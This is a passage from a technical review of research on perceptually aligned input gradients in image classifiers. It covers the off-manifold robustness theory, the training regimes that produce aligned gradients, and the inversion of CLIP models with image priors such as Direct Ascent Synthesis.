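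Because the method shrinks gradients, its apparent robustness could come from gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for it. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than a direct PGD attack, leaving the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy instead of 54%. Doubling AutoAttack's steps raised its success by 0.02%, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Together with the gradient-free attack, these checks make masking an unlikely explanation.

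The penalised network's gradients look much like those of the adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated gradient size with edge strength at each pixel, and found a correlation of −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both the penalised and adversarially trained networks. This is alignment in the weaker sense, at a single unaltered image, but the penalised network acquired it without adversarial training.

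### Directions on and off the manifold

A penalty on gradient length doesn't obviously favour any direction, so it is not clear why shorter gradients should also be more meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues propose an explanation based on the geometry of natural images.

Almost every arrangement of pixels looks like static. Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and the theory treats this part as a manifold, a curved surface with k dimensions inside the d-dimensional space of all pixel values, where k is much smaller than d. The tangent space at an image x is the flat k-dimensional space that touches the surface at x. It contains the small changes that keep the image natural, such as a slight turn of an animal's head. Adding static moves the image off the manifold. A projection matrix P extracts the part of any change that lies in the tangent space, and P⊥ extracts the rest.

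Relative off-manifold robustness compares the effect of off-manifold noise with the effect of all noise. For random noise u with variance σ² in every direction, it is the ratio

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P^{\perp}u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

The lower the ratio, the greater the off-manifold robustness. On-manifold gradient alignment concerns the gradient itself, and measures how much of its squared length points off the manifold:

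$$\rho_2=\frac{\|P^{\perp}\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2}.$$

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two numbers become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For a tiny change u, the output changes by the dot product of the gradient and u, and the average square of this output change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise is kept, the average is σ²‖P⊥∇f‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and gives ρ₂.

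In a two-pixel example where natural images lie along the horizontal axis, the tangent direction is (1, 0). A network with gradient (3, 4) has an off-manifold share of 4²/(3² + 4²) = 16/25 = 0.64, so small random noise changes its output mostly through the vertical direction, which leads away from the natural images. If a penalty shrinks the gradient to (3, 0.5), the share falls to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03, and the angle between the gradient and the manifold drops from 53 to 9 degrees. The gradient changes direction because the penalty shrinks only its off-manifold component.

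The theorem is close to an identity because it restates a fact about gradients as a fact about sensitivity. It doesn't explain why robust training should shrink one component so much more than the other.

### Why the penalty acts mostly off the manifold

The tangent and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the penalty splits into two:

$$\lambda\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2=\lambda\|P\,\nabla_x f\|_2^2+\lambda\|P^{\perp}\nabla_x f\|_2^2.$$

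The classification loss depends only on the network's outputs at training images, which all lie on the manifold. The outputs must change along the manifold to separate the classes, but how steeply they change in other directions doesn't affect this loss. Training can therefore reduce the second term with almost no effect on accuracy, while reducing the first eventually lowers accuracy.

In the two-pixel case, a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) everywhere. Every training image has x₂ = 0, so w₂ never affects an output. Ordinary training leaves w₂ at its random starting value, which is one way to understand why standard networks have noise in their gradients. With any penalty, the best w₂ is zero. If the correct output is 3x₁, x₁² averages 1, and the loss is squared error, the best w₁ is 3/(1 + λ). A light penalty of λ = 0.1 gives 2.73, close to the correct slope. At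 λ = 1 it is 1.5, and at λ = 9 it is 0.3, so the model barely responds to the feature it should be using.

In a deep network, the same weights influence the gradient in all directions, so training may not be able to flatten the output off the manifold without also flattening it along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues assume that it can, and rely on experiments to support this assumption. They say they have no rigorous explanation of how off-manifold robustness emerges from robust training.

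### The best possible classifier and the signal manifold

A gradient can lie along the manifold of natural images and still be irrelevant to the class. For example, replacing the grass behind a dog with sand produces another natural image, but it still shows a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is the data manifold with the distractor masked out.

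Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of images in every class. Its gradient for class i is

$$\nabla_x\log p(i|x)=\nabla_x\log p(x|i)-\sum_j p(j|x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x|j).$$

Each term on the right points towards more probable images of some class. The proof assumes that these directions lie along the manifold, so their combination does too. The distractor contributes the same vector d to every class's term. Since the probabilities p(j|x) add up to one, its total contribution is d − d = 0, and the gradient contains only signal.

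From this, Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. The conjecture has some weak points. As they acknowledge, in a dataset with many varied classes the background is usually informative about the class, so no mask can remove it and the signal is the entire image. ImageNet is probably such a dataset. The proof also places all classes on one surface. If dogs and cats occupy separate surfaces, moving from a dog to a cat means leaving the dog surface, and an ideal classifier's gradient need not be tangent to it. Finally, trained networks are not Bayes-optimal, so the theorem is relevant to them only to the extent that robust training brings them closer to Bayes optimality.

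### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 using four methods: a gradient penalty, training on noisy images, a penalty on how much the output changes under noise, and L2 adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method from negligible to extreme and repeated the main experiments with ten random seeds. For ImageNet, they used adversarially trained networks released by others and trained more of their own on a version with 64-by-64-pixel images.

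They estimated tangent spaces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Theirs compressed each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers, and varying these slightly gives 128 directions of natural change. They then added random noise to images, either along these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

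Input gradients were compared with a diffusion model's score using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look. It feeds both pictures into AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compares the resulting activations.

All the training methods produced the same pattern:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
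|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | strong | strong | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weak | strong | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | weak | weak | falls steeply | declining |

With little or no regularisation, the CIFAR-10 networks responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Stronger regularisation reduced the off-manifold response but left the on-manifold response roughly constant, just as w₂ vanishes before w₁ changes much in the linear example. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell, along with accuracy. The similarity between gradient and score rose with regularisation, peaked at intermediate strengths and then fell. It also fell at extreme strengths in the small-image ImageNet networks, but among the released full-size networks it only rose with robustness.

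The decline is the most informative result. The off-manifold account predicts it, because an excessive penalty removes the response to the features that distinguish the classes. If perceptual alignment simply came with robustness, more robustness should never reduce it.

The experiments also bear on whether noise in training or averaging at test time aligns the gradients of smoothed networks, which the pictures from those networks left open. Srinivas and colleagues use "randomized smoothing" to mean training on noisy images, and they mention no averaging when they describe how they computed the gradients. If they computed them without averaging, noise in training is enough on its own to align the gradients, at least on unaltered images.

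The sensitivity curves that Srinivas and colleagues report cross, which shows that robust training changes the balance between on- and off-manifold sensitivity in the predicted direction, but not that the gradients lie mostly on the manifold. The curves compare perturbations of a fixed size, and a random perturbation of fixed length spreads over all the directions available to it. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the 128 tangent directions leave 2,944 others, 23 times as many. If on- and off-manifold perturbations of the same length have equal effects, the squared gradient is therefore 23 times larger off the manifold, an off-manifold share of 96%. For that share to drop below half, the on-manifold response has to be about five times the off-manifold one.

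In another experiment, which did not rely on estimated tangent spaces, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below handwritten digits as a known distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This supports the signal-manifold idea in a case where the distractor is unambiguous, though signal and distractor are rarely so easy to separate in photographs.

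### How good a yardstick is the diffusion score?

Srinivas and colleagues would have preferred to compare a model's gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has one. They used the score for each class, the gradient of log p(x | y), and list this substitution as a limitation. By Bayes' rule, the score is the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient plus the gradient of log p(x), which points towards more natural images and is the same for every class. A model's gradient could therefore match the score quite well even if following it sharpened any image without making it look more like a horse or a ship.

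The problem is worse for the main CIFAR-10 results. Those experiments used a diffusion model without class labels and summed the classifier's gradients over all ten classes, so the comparison contains no class-specific information. Repeating it with a class-conditional diffusion model showed no qualitative difference. That may be reassuring, or it may mean that the general term dominates both comparisons. Ganz and colleagues point out that the scores with and without a class label are almost identical at low noise levels.

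Ganz and colleagues also provide a better reference, the conditional score minus the unconditional one, which estimates the ideal classifier's gradient on noisy images. Researchers could repeat the LPIPS comparison with this reference. They would also need to check LPIPS against people's judgements of gradients, since it was designed for ordinary pictures.

Even a perfect alignment score on unaltered images would not explain image synthesis. The theorem concerns infinitesimal changes, whereas a large-epsilon targeted attack moves an ImageNet picture a distance of 40. Informally, the account could extend to large changes if each step runs along the manifold, because the picture would then stay close to natural images, where the next gradient is again meaningful. But the manifold is curved and small departures could accumulate, and Srinivas and colleagues did not test this.

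### Later measurements

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured much the same property for a different purpose. It studied attacks that reconstruct the faces used to train a private classifier. These attacks search the outputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so they follow the classifier's gradient only in directions the generator can produce. The generator thus acts as an image prior that discards the off-manifold part of every gradient.

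Their alignment score is the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by its total length, which is √(1 − ρ₂), or 0.6 for the gradient (3, 4). A random vector scores about √(k/d). Standard classifiers scored only slightly higher, and their scores stayed low throughout the reconstruction even as the classifier's confidence rose. This confirms half of the off-manifold account, that standard networks' gradients point almost entirely off the manifold. It also explains how a prior can produce recognisable faces from a classifier with noisy gradients.

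Peng and colleagues then trained classifiers with an extra term that favours gradients along the manifold, which made recognisable faces easier to reconstruct from them. Averaging the gradient over perturbed copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, also improved the reconstructions. Both results suggest that the part of the gradient tangent to the manifold carries the useful information.

Robustness predicts such reconstructions too. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, strengthened the attacks and applied them to models trained in 13 ways. Earlier work had predicted reconstruction from a model's clean and adversarial accuracy, using a formula fitted to only three privacy defences. With the usual attack and scoring, the formula fit the wider set poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317 (1 would be perfect). The pseudo-R² rose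 to 0.740 when they used the stronger attacks and scored the faces with an adversarially trained network. They suggest that gradients along the manifold could cause both robustness and easy reconstruction, but a correlation obtained through a generator can't establish that. They also caution that the manifold of a generator's outputs is not the signal manifold.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a result that is harder for the account to explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise, followed a network's gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of a class, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images span. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spanned about 3,060 of the possible 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. Across 18 networks, the images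 from more robust networks spanned fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks were far from the figure for natural images. The generated images showed signs of matching human perception only for the few classes with the lowest dimension.

Ignoring off-manifold changes does not shrink the set of images a network confidently accepts. In the two-pixel example, a network with gradient (3, 0) is equally confident whatever the value of the second pixel, so this set extends without limit away from the natural images. People, by contrast, stop seeing a cat once static swamps the picture. Off-manifold robustness may explain why gradients near natural images look meaningful, but a search that starts from noise needs something more, such as confidence that drops as an image becomes less natural.

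### How much robustness alignment requires

The three regimes imply that alignment needs some robustness but not the maximum. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) had already studied the lower end of robustness. They adversarially trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different L∞ budgets and tested each with a ten-step PGD attack.

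| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Gradients from all four adversarially trained networks followed the objects in the pictures. An untargeted attack on these networks with a budget of 32/255 turned a cat into something like a dog, or a truck into something like a car. The same attack on the standard network added only noise. The network trained at 1/255 showed these effects without losing any clean accuracy.

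Aggarwal and colleagues judged the images by eye, but they also measured how well the networks could locate birds in photographs without having been trained on locations. With the class known, a standard ResNet-50 placed the box correctly 60.37% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 77.93% at the smallest of three budgets, but the figure fell to 74.55% and then 69.93% as the budget grew. This early peak resembles the one that Srinivas and colleagues found later, although localisation is not the same thing as alignment.

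Even the least robust of these networks is consistent with the claim that alignment requires robustness. Its accuracy under attack is only 4.53% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, but it is 34.33% at 4/255, where a standard network's accuracy is close to zero.

In their test of the converse, whether alignment brings robustness, Ganz and colleagues used the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{y_t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_{y_t},\;g(x,y_t)\big)\Big),$$

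where g is the reference direction and the sum runs over all classes y_t. The penalty constrains the gradient's direction but not its length. For g, they used one arbitrary training picture per class in the simplest version, and the difference between the conditional and unconditional diffusion scores in the most elaborate. They confirmed with large-epsilon targeted attacks that the networks had acquired aligned gradients, and then measured robustness with AutoAttack.

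| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean accuracy | L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion reference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, L2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Vision Transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision Transformer, one picture per class | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
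| Vision Transformer, diffusion reference | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision Transformer, L2 adversarial training | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Increasing λ made the targeted pictures more convincing and the networks more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion reference gave 65.96% accuracy under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with about 46% for adversarial training, which is known to need a lot of data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it gave 25.21%, compared with 2.37% for a standard network.

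The diffusion reference gives far more information than a class label because it shows how each class would change every pixel. Some of the robustness may come from that information rather than from alignment itself. The version with one picture per class is a useful control, and it still gave a ResNet-18 substantial robustness.

The two-pixel example suggests why alignment should help, but only up to a point. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when f falls by 1. With gradient (3, 4), the shortest change that does this has length 1/5, or 0.2. With gradient (3, 0.5), it is 0.33. In a space of 3,072 dimensions with 128 tangent directions, a randomly oriented gradient has only 1/24 of its squared length along the manifold, so removing the off-manifold part would lengthen the shortest attack by a factor of √24, or nearly five. But the shortest attack can never be longer than the distance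 to the decision boundary along the manifold, so a network with well-aligned gradients can still be fragile if that distance is short. Among the networks of Ganz and colleagues, the Vision Transformers trained on simple references come closest to this. Their gradients were visibly better aligned than a standard network's, yet they had almost no accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, though they had 14–15% at the L2 budget.

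Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried an even simpler reference on ImageNet, the edges of the image. Training class gradients to match an edge map gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. However, each image has the same edge map for every class, so their experiment concerns gradients that resemble the image, not gradients that would draw a chosen class. *DeepDefense* (2025) goes further by constraining the loss gradient to be a multiple of the image, so that changes perpendicular to the image have no first-order effect on the loss. Such a gradient would look exactly like the image or its negative, and would not show what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

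In one of their failed attempts, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the absolute values of its gradient followed the edges in an image. They did, but the gradient's sign flipped over short distances, and the network was not robust. Many published gradient maps show only absolute values, so a model with a clean map may still have gradients that produce nothing recognizable when used to change an image.

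## Inverting ordinary CLIP models

CLIP looks like a good candidate for perceptual alignment without robustness. OpenAI trained it without adversarial examples, and Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, cite experiments from 2021 in which small, targeted pixel changes fooled it. Several groups have made recognisable pictures by optimising an image until its embedding, the vector CLIP computes for it, matches that of a text. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and used no pretrained image generator. But they all added an image prior, so the pictures don't directly show what CLIP's gradients alone would produce.

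### Plain pixel ascent

The simplest inversion changes the pixels directly. Let f(I) be the embedding of an image I, and let u be the target embedding, usually that of a text. The optimisation follows the gradient of

$$\cos\big(f(I),u\big)=\frac{f(I)\cdot u}{\|f(I)\|\,\|u\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. According to Fort and Whitaker, the resulting image often matches the target almost perfectly but looks like meaningless noise to people. They illustrate this with a picture and give no figures for the match. Standard ImageNet classifiers fail in much the same way under a large-epsilon targeted attack.

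A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, while the embedding has only 512, so around any image at least 150,016 independent directions of change leave the embedding the same to first order. An enormous number of images match a given text, and very few of them look like photographs. This explains why a noisy image can match the text, but not why following CLIP's gradient leads to one. The representations of adversarially trained networks are also much smaller than the images, yet following their gradients without a prior produces recognisable objects.

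### Augmentations and smoothness penalties

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, obtained recognisable pictures by adding several priors to pixel ascent. With V for CLIP's image network, T for its text network and p for the prompt, they solved

$$\max_x\; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\,\|x\|_1 .$$

A is a random augmentation, a change that should not affect what the picture shows. At each step, a batch of differently altered copies must all match the text. The alterations combine a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a shift of up to 10%, rescaling, random colour changes and, half the time, Gaussian noise. The total variation TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it makes the image smoother. The L1 penalty discourages large pixel values.

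The image starts as noise at 64 by 64 pixels. It grows to 128 by 128 at step 900 and to 224 by 224 at step 1,800 of 3,400. This schedule is also a prior, because the broad layout has to form before there are enough pixels for fine detail.

The results include a panda mixing chemicals in a laboratory and portraits of recognisable actors. Among the mistakes, the picture for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. Other research had found that shuffling the words of a sentence barely changes CLIP's scores, so CLIP probably overlooked the word order here too.

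The content also depends on the training data. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the names of nine celebrities 100 times each, using three CLIP models with the same architecture, and checked the pictures with a filter for explicit content. For one actress, the filter flagged 94 pictures from OpenAI's model, 43 from a model trained on the public dataset LAION-2B and 53 from one trained on the smaller LAION-400M. An image prior shared by all three models cannot explain these differences.

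To test how the amount of training data affects inversion, they compared three CLIP models with ResNet-50 image networks, trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-text pairs. They found that more data gave better inversions and the models trained on the small datasets gave poor ones. However, they judged quality from example pictures, without a metric or human raters. The datasets also come from different sources, so size may not be the only cause. If the difference is real, the model contributes to the quality of the pictures as well as their content.

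They also thought their CLIP pictures were much better than earlier inversions of ImageNet classifiers, and suspected this was because ImageNet has only about a million images. The comparison is informal, and the earlier work relied mainly on a different augmentation. CLIP also differs from an ImageNet classifier in both its training objective and its data.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker changed how the optimisation represents the image. Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) builds it from components P_r at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

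$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The method enlarges each component to full size and adds them together. The tanh function then keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The optimisation adjusts all the components at once, using the gradient of the similarity between the image's embedding and the target.

The chain rule shows how this alters CLIP's gradient. Write z for the sum inside the tanh, g for the gradient of the score with respect to z, and U_r for the enlargement from resolution r. Component P_r then receives the gradient U_rᵀg. A step of size η on every component changes z by

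$$\Delta z=\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g=\eta\,Kg .$$

The matrix K depends only on how the components are enlarged, so it is the same filter for every model and every prompt. One value at resolution r covers about (224/r)² pixels. It collects the gradient from all of them and then changes them together. A pattern with k cycles across the picture fits only into components with r of at least 2k, so K multiplies it by roughly

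$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2\approx 224^2\Big(\frac{1}{2k}-\frac{1}{224}\Big).$$

This factor is about 3,000 for a pattern with 8 cycles and about 28 for one with 100 cycles. For the same gradient strength, broad shapes therefore grow about 100 times as fast as fine texture. The filter makes the optimisation much more likely to reach a match through broad shapes, but it does not exclude any image, since the largest component alone can represent all of them.

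Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2. Each step used 32 altered copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They averaged the gradients from three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. They also added other target texts, some with negative weights. One of these was "Optical Character Recognition", which they used to keep the words of the prompt from appearing in the picture, since CLIP can score the written word "volcano" as a good match for a volcano.

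Their ablation consists of three pictures. Optimising raw pixels produced an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and using three CLIP models introduced some structure, but the picture was incoherent. The full method, which used the same three models but parameterised the image with multi-resolution components, produced a natural-looking image. They report that neither the augmentations nor the components are enough alone.

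The power spectrum of a picture shows how much of its contrast comes from broad shapes and how much from fine detail. In natural photographs, power is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. Fort and Whitaker found the same spectrum in a DAS image and took it as evidence that the prior guides the optimisation well. The spectrum is not evidence about CLIP, because the filter would produce roughly the same result even from a gradient that was pure static. For broad patterns, K's factor is proportional to 1/k, and power is the square of amplitude.

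Fort and Whitaker say that one model is sufficient and that using three improves the pictures only marginally. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason, but they don't name these models or give figures. If they are right, the multi-resolution prior cannot produce good pictures from every CLIP model, and contrastive training does not automatically give a model what CLIP contributes to the pictures.

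### Implicit inversion

*Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) stores the image in a small neural network instead of as pixels. This network, called an implicit neural representation, takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. It has five hidden layers of 256 units with sine-based activations. The optimisation changes the network's weights until CLIP's embedding of the rendered image matches the target. CLIP, a ViT-B/32 model from OpenAI, stays fixed.

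The image network has more than 260,000 weights, which is more than the number of pixel values in the picture. Like the DAS components, it acts as a prior mainly by making some changes easier than others. Different layers tend to represent different spatial frequencies, and a schedule raises the learning rate of one layer at a time, moving from coarse structure to fine detail over 400 steps.

The full method adds information from real photographs. It searches a captioned image collection, LAION Aesthetics, for the caption closest to the prompt and starts from a blurred version of that caption's image. It then uses 256 nearby image-caption pairs from the collection to find a rotation that reduces the systematic offset between CLIP's text and image embeddings, and applies it to the prompt's embedding. During the optimisation, an extra "blending" loss pulls the picture's embedding towards a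 weighted average of eight similar photographs' embeddings.

D’Orazio and colleagues describe the starting representation as adversarially robust, which could easily give the wrong impression. When they fit the small image network to the blurred photograph, they search for changes to that network's weights that damage the reconstruction most, and train it to withstand them. If φ is the set of weights, x is the photograph and L is the reconstruction loss, they solve

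$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma\|\phi\|} L\big(f_{\phi+\Delta},\,\mathrm{blur}(x)\big).$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but the perturbation Δ changes the weights that encode one picture, not CLIP's weights or input. It therefore doesn't make CLIP more robust.

They tested the methods on 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the Inception Score and CLIPSIM, which is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and its caption. The conference version, *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (2026), adds a "plain" variant that starts from random weights and drops the rotation and the blending loss.

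| Method, with CLIP's weights unchanged | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| DAS, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| DAS, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.36 | 36.9 |
| Implicit inversion, plain | 92.7 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| Implicit inversion, full | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

A latent diffusion model trained to generate images reached an FID of 23.3, so even the best inversion was far from matching the statistics of real photographs. The table is also evidence against Fort and Whitaker's view that additional CLIP models help only marginally. Using three CLIP models instead of one lowered the FID of DAS by 40 points and raised CLIPSIM from 22.7 to 36.9.

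CLIPSIM is a poor measure of success here, because it is close to the quantity that the methods optimise. The pictures from Kazemi and colleagues' method score by far the highest on it and have the lowest Inception Score. D’Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target embedding. Their own ablation, on 1,000 captions, shows a similar conflict between CLIP's score and realism:

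| Implicit inversion | FID | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 |
| Without the layer schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 |
| Without weight perturbations | 121.0 | 43.0 |
| Without the schedule or the rotation | 111.3 | 46.4 |
| Without the schedule or the blending loss | 119.7 | 49.5 |

In the last three rows, removing parts of the prior raised CLIP's score and made the images less realistic. The prior was therefore steering the optimisation away from images that CLIP scores more highly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CLIP's gradients point towards natural images and need only slight correction from the prior.

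The role of the layer schedule is unclear from these results. Removing only the schedule gave the worst FID, but removing the rotation as well returned the FID almost to that of the full method. D'Orazio and colleagues conclude that each component has a distinct, complementary role, but the schedule evidently interacts with the other components.

The full method retrieves photographs that resemble the prompt, so some of the content in its images could come from them, but two results make them unlikely to be the main source. The plain variant, which uses no retrieved photographs, still has a better FID than DAS. D’Orazio and colleagues also started from deliberately unsuitable images, such as a lake for the prompt "Some oranges are stacked up in a bowl". The final pictures still showed what the prompt described, although the starting image influenced the arrangement of objects and, more strongly,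 the colours. Starting from a neon-lit city caused more visible artefacts.

### What the prior selects

The case that CLIP is aligned without robustness is strongest for image content. Smoothness penalties and multi-resolution components are the same for every prompt, so the difference between an image of a volcano and one of a castle must come from CLIP.

But the prior may still determine whether the picture is recognisable at all. If a recognisable image and a noisy one have the same CLIP embedding, they are equally similar to every text and so get the same score. If plain ascent then reaches the noisy image and DAS reaches the recognisable one, the prior accounts for the difference. Peng and colleagues' face reconstructions, which used an image generator as the prior, are consistent with this explanation.

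Augmentations complicate this division between model and prior. An adversarial pattern may match the text only when every pixel is in the right place, so CLIP's score drops if the pattern shifts slightly, whereas a shifted picture of a volcano still matches. Averaging the score over shifted and noisy copies can therefore distinguish two images whose own embeddings are identical. In that case, part of the selection comes from CLIP's responses to nearby images.

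One could treat this averaged CLIP as the model, just as randomized smoothing treats an average over noisy copies as a classifier. Fort and Whitaker's ablation suggests that the averaged model's gradients are partly aligned, because combining augmentations with several models produced some structure even without the multi-resolution components. But averaging over noise can also make a classifier more robust. The averaged model would show alignment without robustness only if it were fooled by attacks that account for the averaging, not just by attacks on a single, unaltered CLIP input.

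A more fundamental objection is that plain pixel ascent has a bias of its own. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the limit is on the L2 distance in pixel values, the best small step is proportional to the gradient g. If the limit is instead on

$$\Delta^{\top}K^{-1}\Delta,$$

which makes fine texture "cost" more than broad shapes, the best step is proportional to Kg, the direction that DAS follows. Human vision doesn't weight all pixel changes equally either, so someone could argue that DAS shows CLIP's gradient under a more suitable measure of distance.

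DAS can reasonably be described as using a distance measure that favours broad shapes, but this changes the question. The 2019 experiments compared standard and adversarially trained networks using L2 pixel distance, and under that measure ordinary CLIP behaves like a standard network. If researchers switch to a measure that favours broad shapes, they also have to apply it to the standard networks, some of which might then pass the test too.

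On the usual definition, ordinary CLIP belongs in the bottom-right cell of the table of possible outcomes, with neither robustness nor aligned raw gradients. This is consistent with the claim that alignment requires robustness. The evidence about its raw gradients is thin, mainly Fort and Whitaker's description and example picture, but it clearly suggests that the gradients are not aligned.

### Controls that would separate the model from the prior

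The most useful control would run DAS, with the same settings, on an ImageNet classifier with the CLIP model's architecture. Both runs would target the same classes, and people would name what each picture showed without knowing which model had produced it. Similar results would mean that the prior can make recognisable pictures from any competent classifier. If the CLIP pictures were much easier to recognise, CLIP's training must have put more usable visual information into the model's gradients.

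Inverting a network with random weights would show how much the prior contributes without any learning. Such a network has no meaningful text embeddings, so the target would have to be the embedding of a photograph. Fort and Whitaker reconstructed photographs from their CLIP embeddings, recovering the main objects, layout and colours from 512 numbers. A random network might also preserve some of the layout and colours, so only what CLIP recovers beyond that would count as learned.

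Fort and Whitaker write that the seeds of generation are "hidden in all discriminative models", but they report neither of these controls. Outside CLIP, they tried the multi-resolution components in an older style-transfer method and found the results more pleasing, with fewer fine-grained artefacts, though they acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat subjective. Others have run parts of the controls. Kazemi and colleagues varied the training data of CLIP models, and Engstrom and colleagues had earlier tested image priors on VGG16, though weaker ones than DAS uses.

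Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, come closer to the ideal comparison. They inverted VGG19, CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. They used the same Deep Image Prior for all three, which generates the picture with an untrained convolutional network. They took features from intermediate layers for 64 ImageNet photographs, added noise to the features and tried to recover the photographs.

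In VGG19, this worked well for the lower and middle layers, even when the noise had changed the features considerably. Onoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and in the lower layers of CLIP. These results don't suggest that CLIP is unusually easy to invert. However, the experiment wasn't meant to rank the models, and it didn't test text prompts or CLIP's final embedding. Intermediate layers also retain much more detail about a photograph than a text does, so the optimisation has far more to guide it.

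### SigLIP, DINO and learned priors

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the DAS prior to Gemma 3, a Google model that processes text and images. Its image encoder is a version of SigLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs, like CLIP, but with a different loss. The researchers took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of the language model, then optimised an image until its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. The gradient therefore passes through the image encoder and part of the language model.

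They started from a grey image of 448 by 448 pixels and optimised components at resolutions about 20 pixels apart, with random shifts and noise. Another term favoured a single object in the centre. They tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5 what the pictures showed. Given the category as a hint, it recognised more than half of the animals at layer 1, as well as 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. There are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals.

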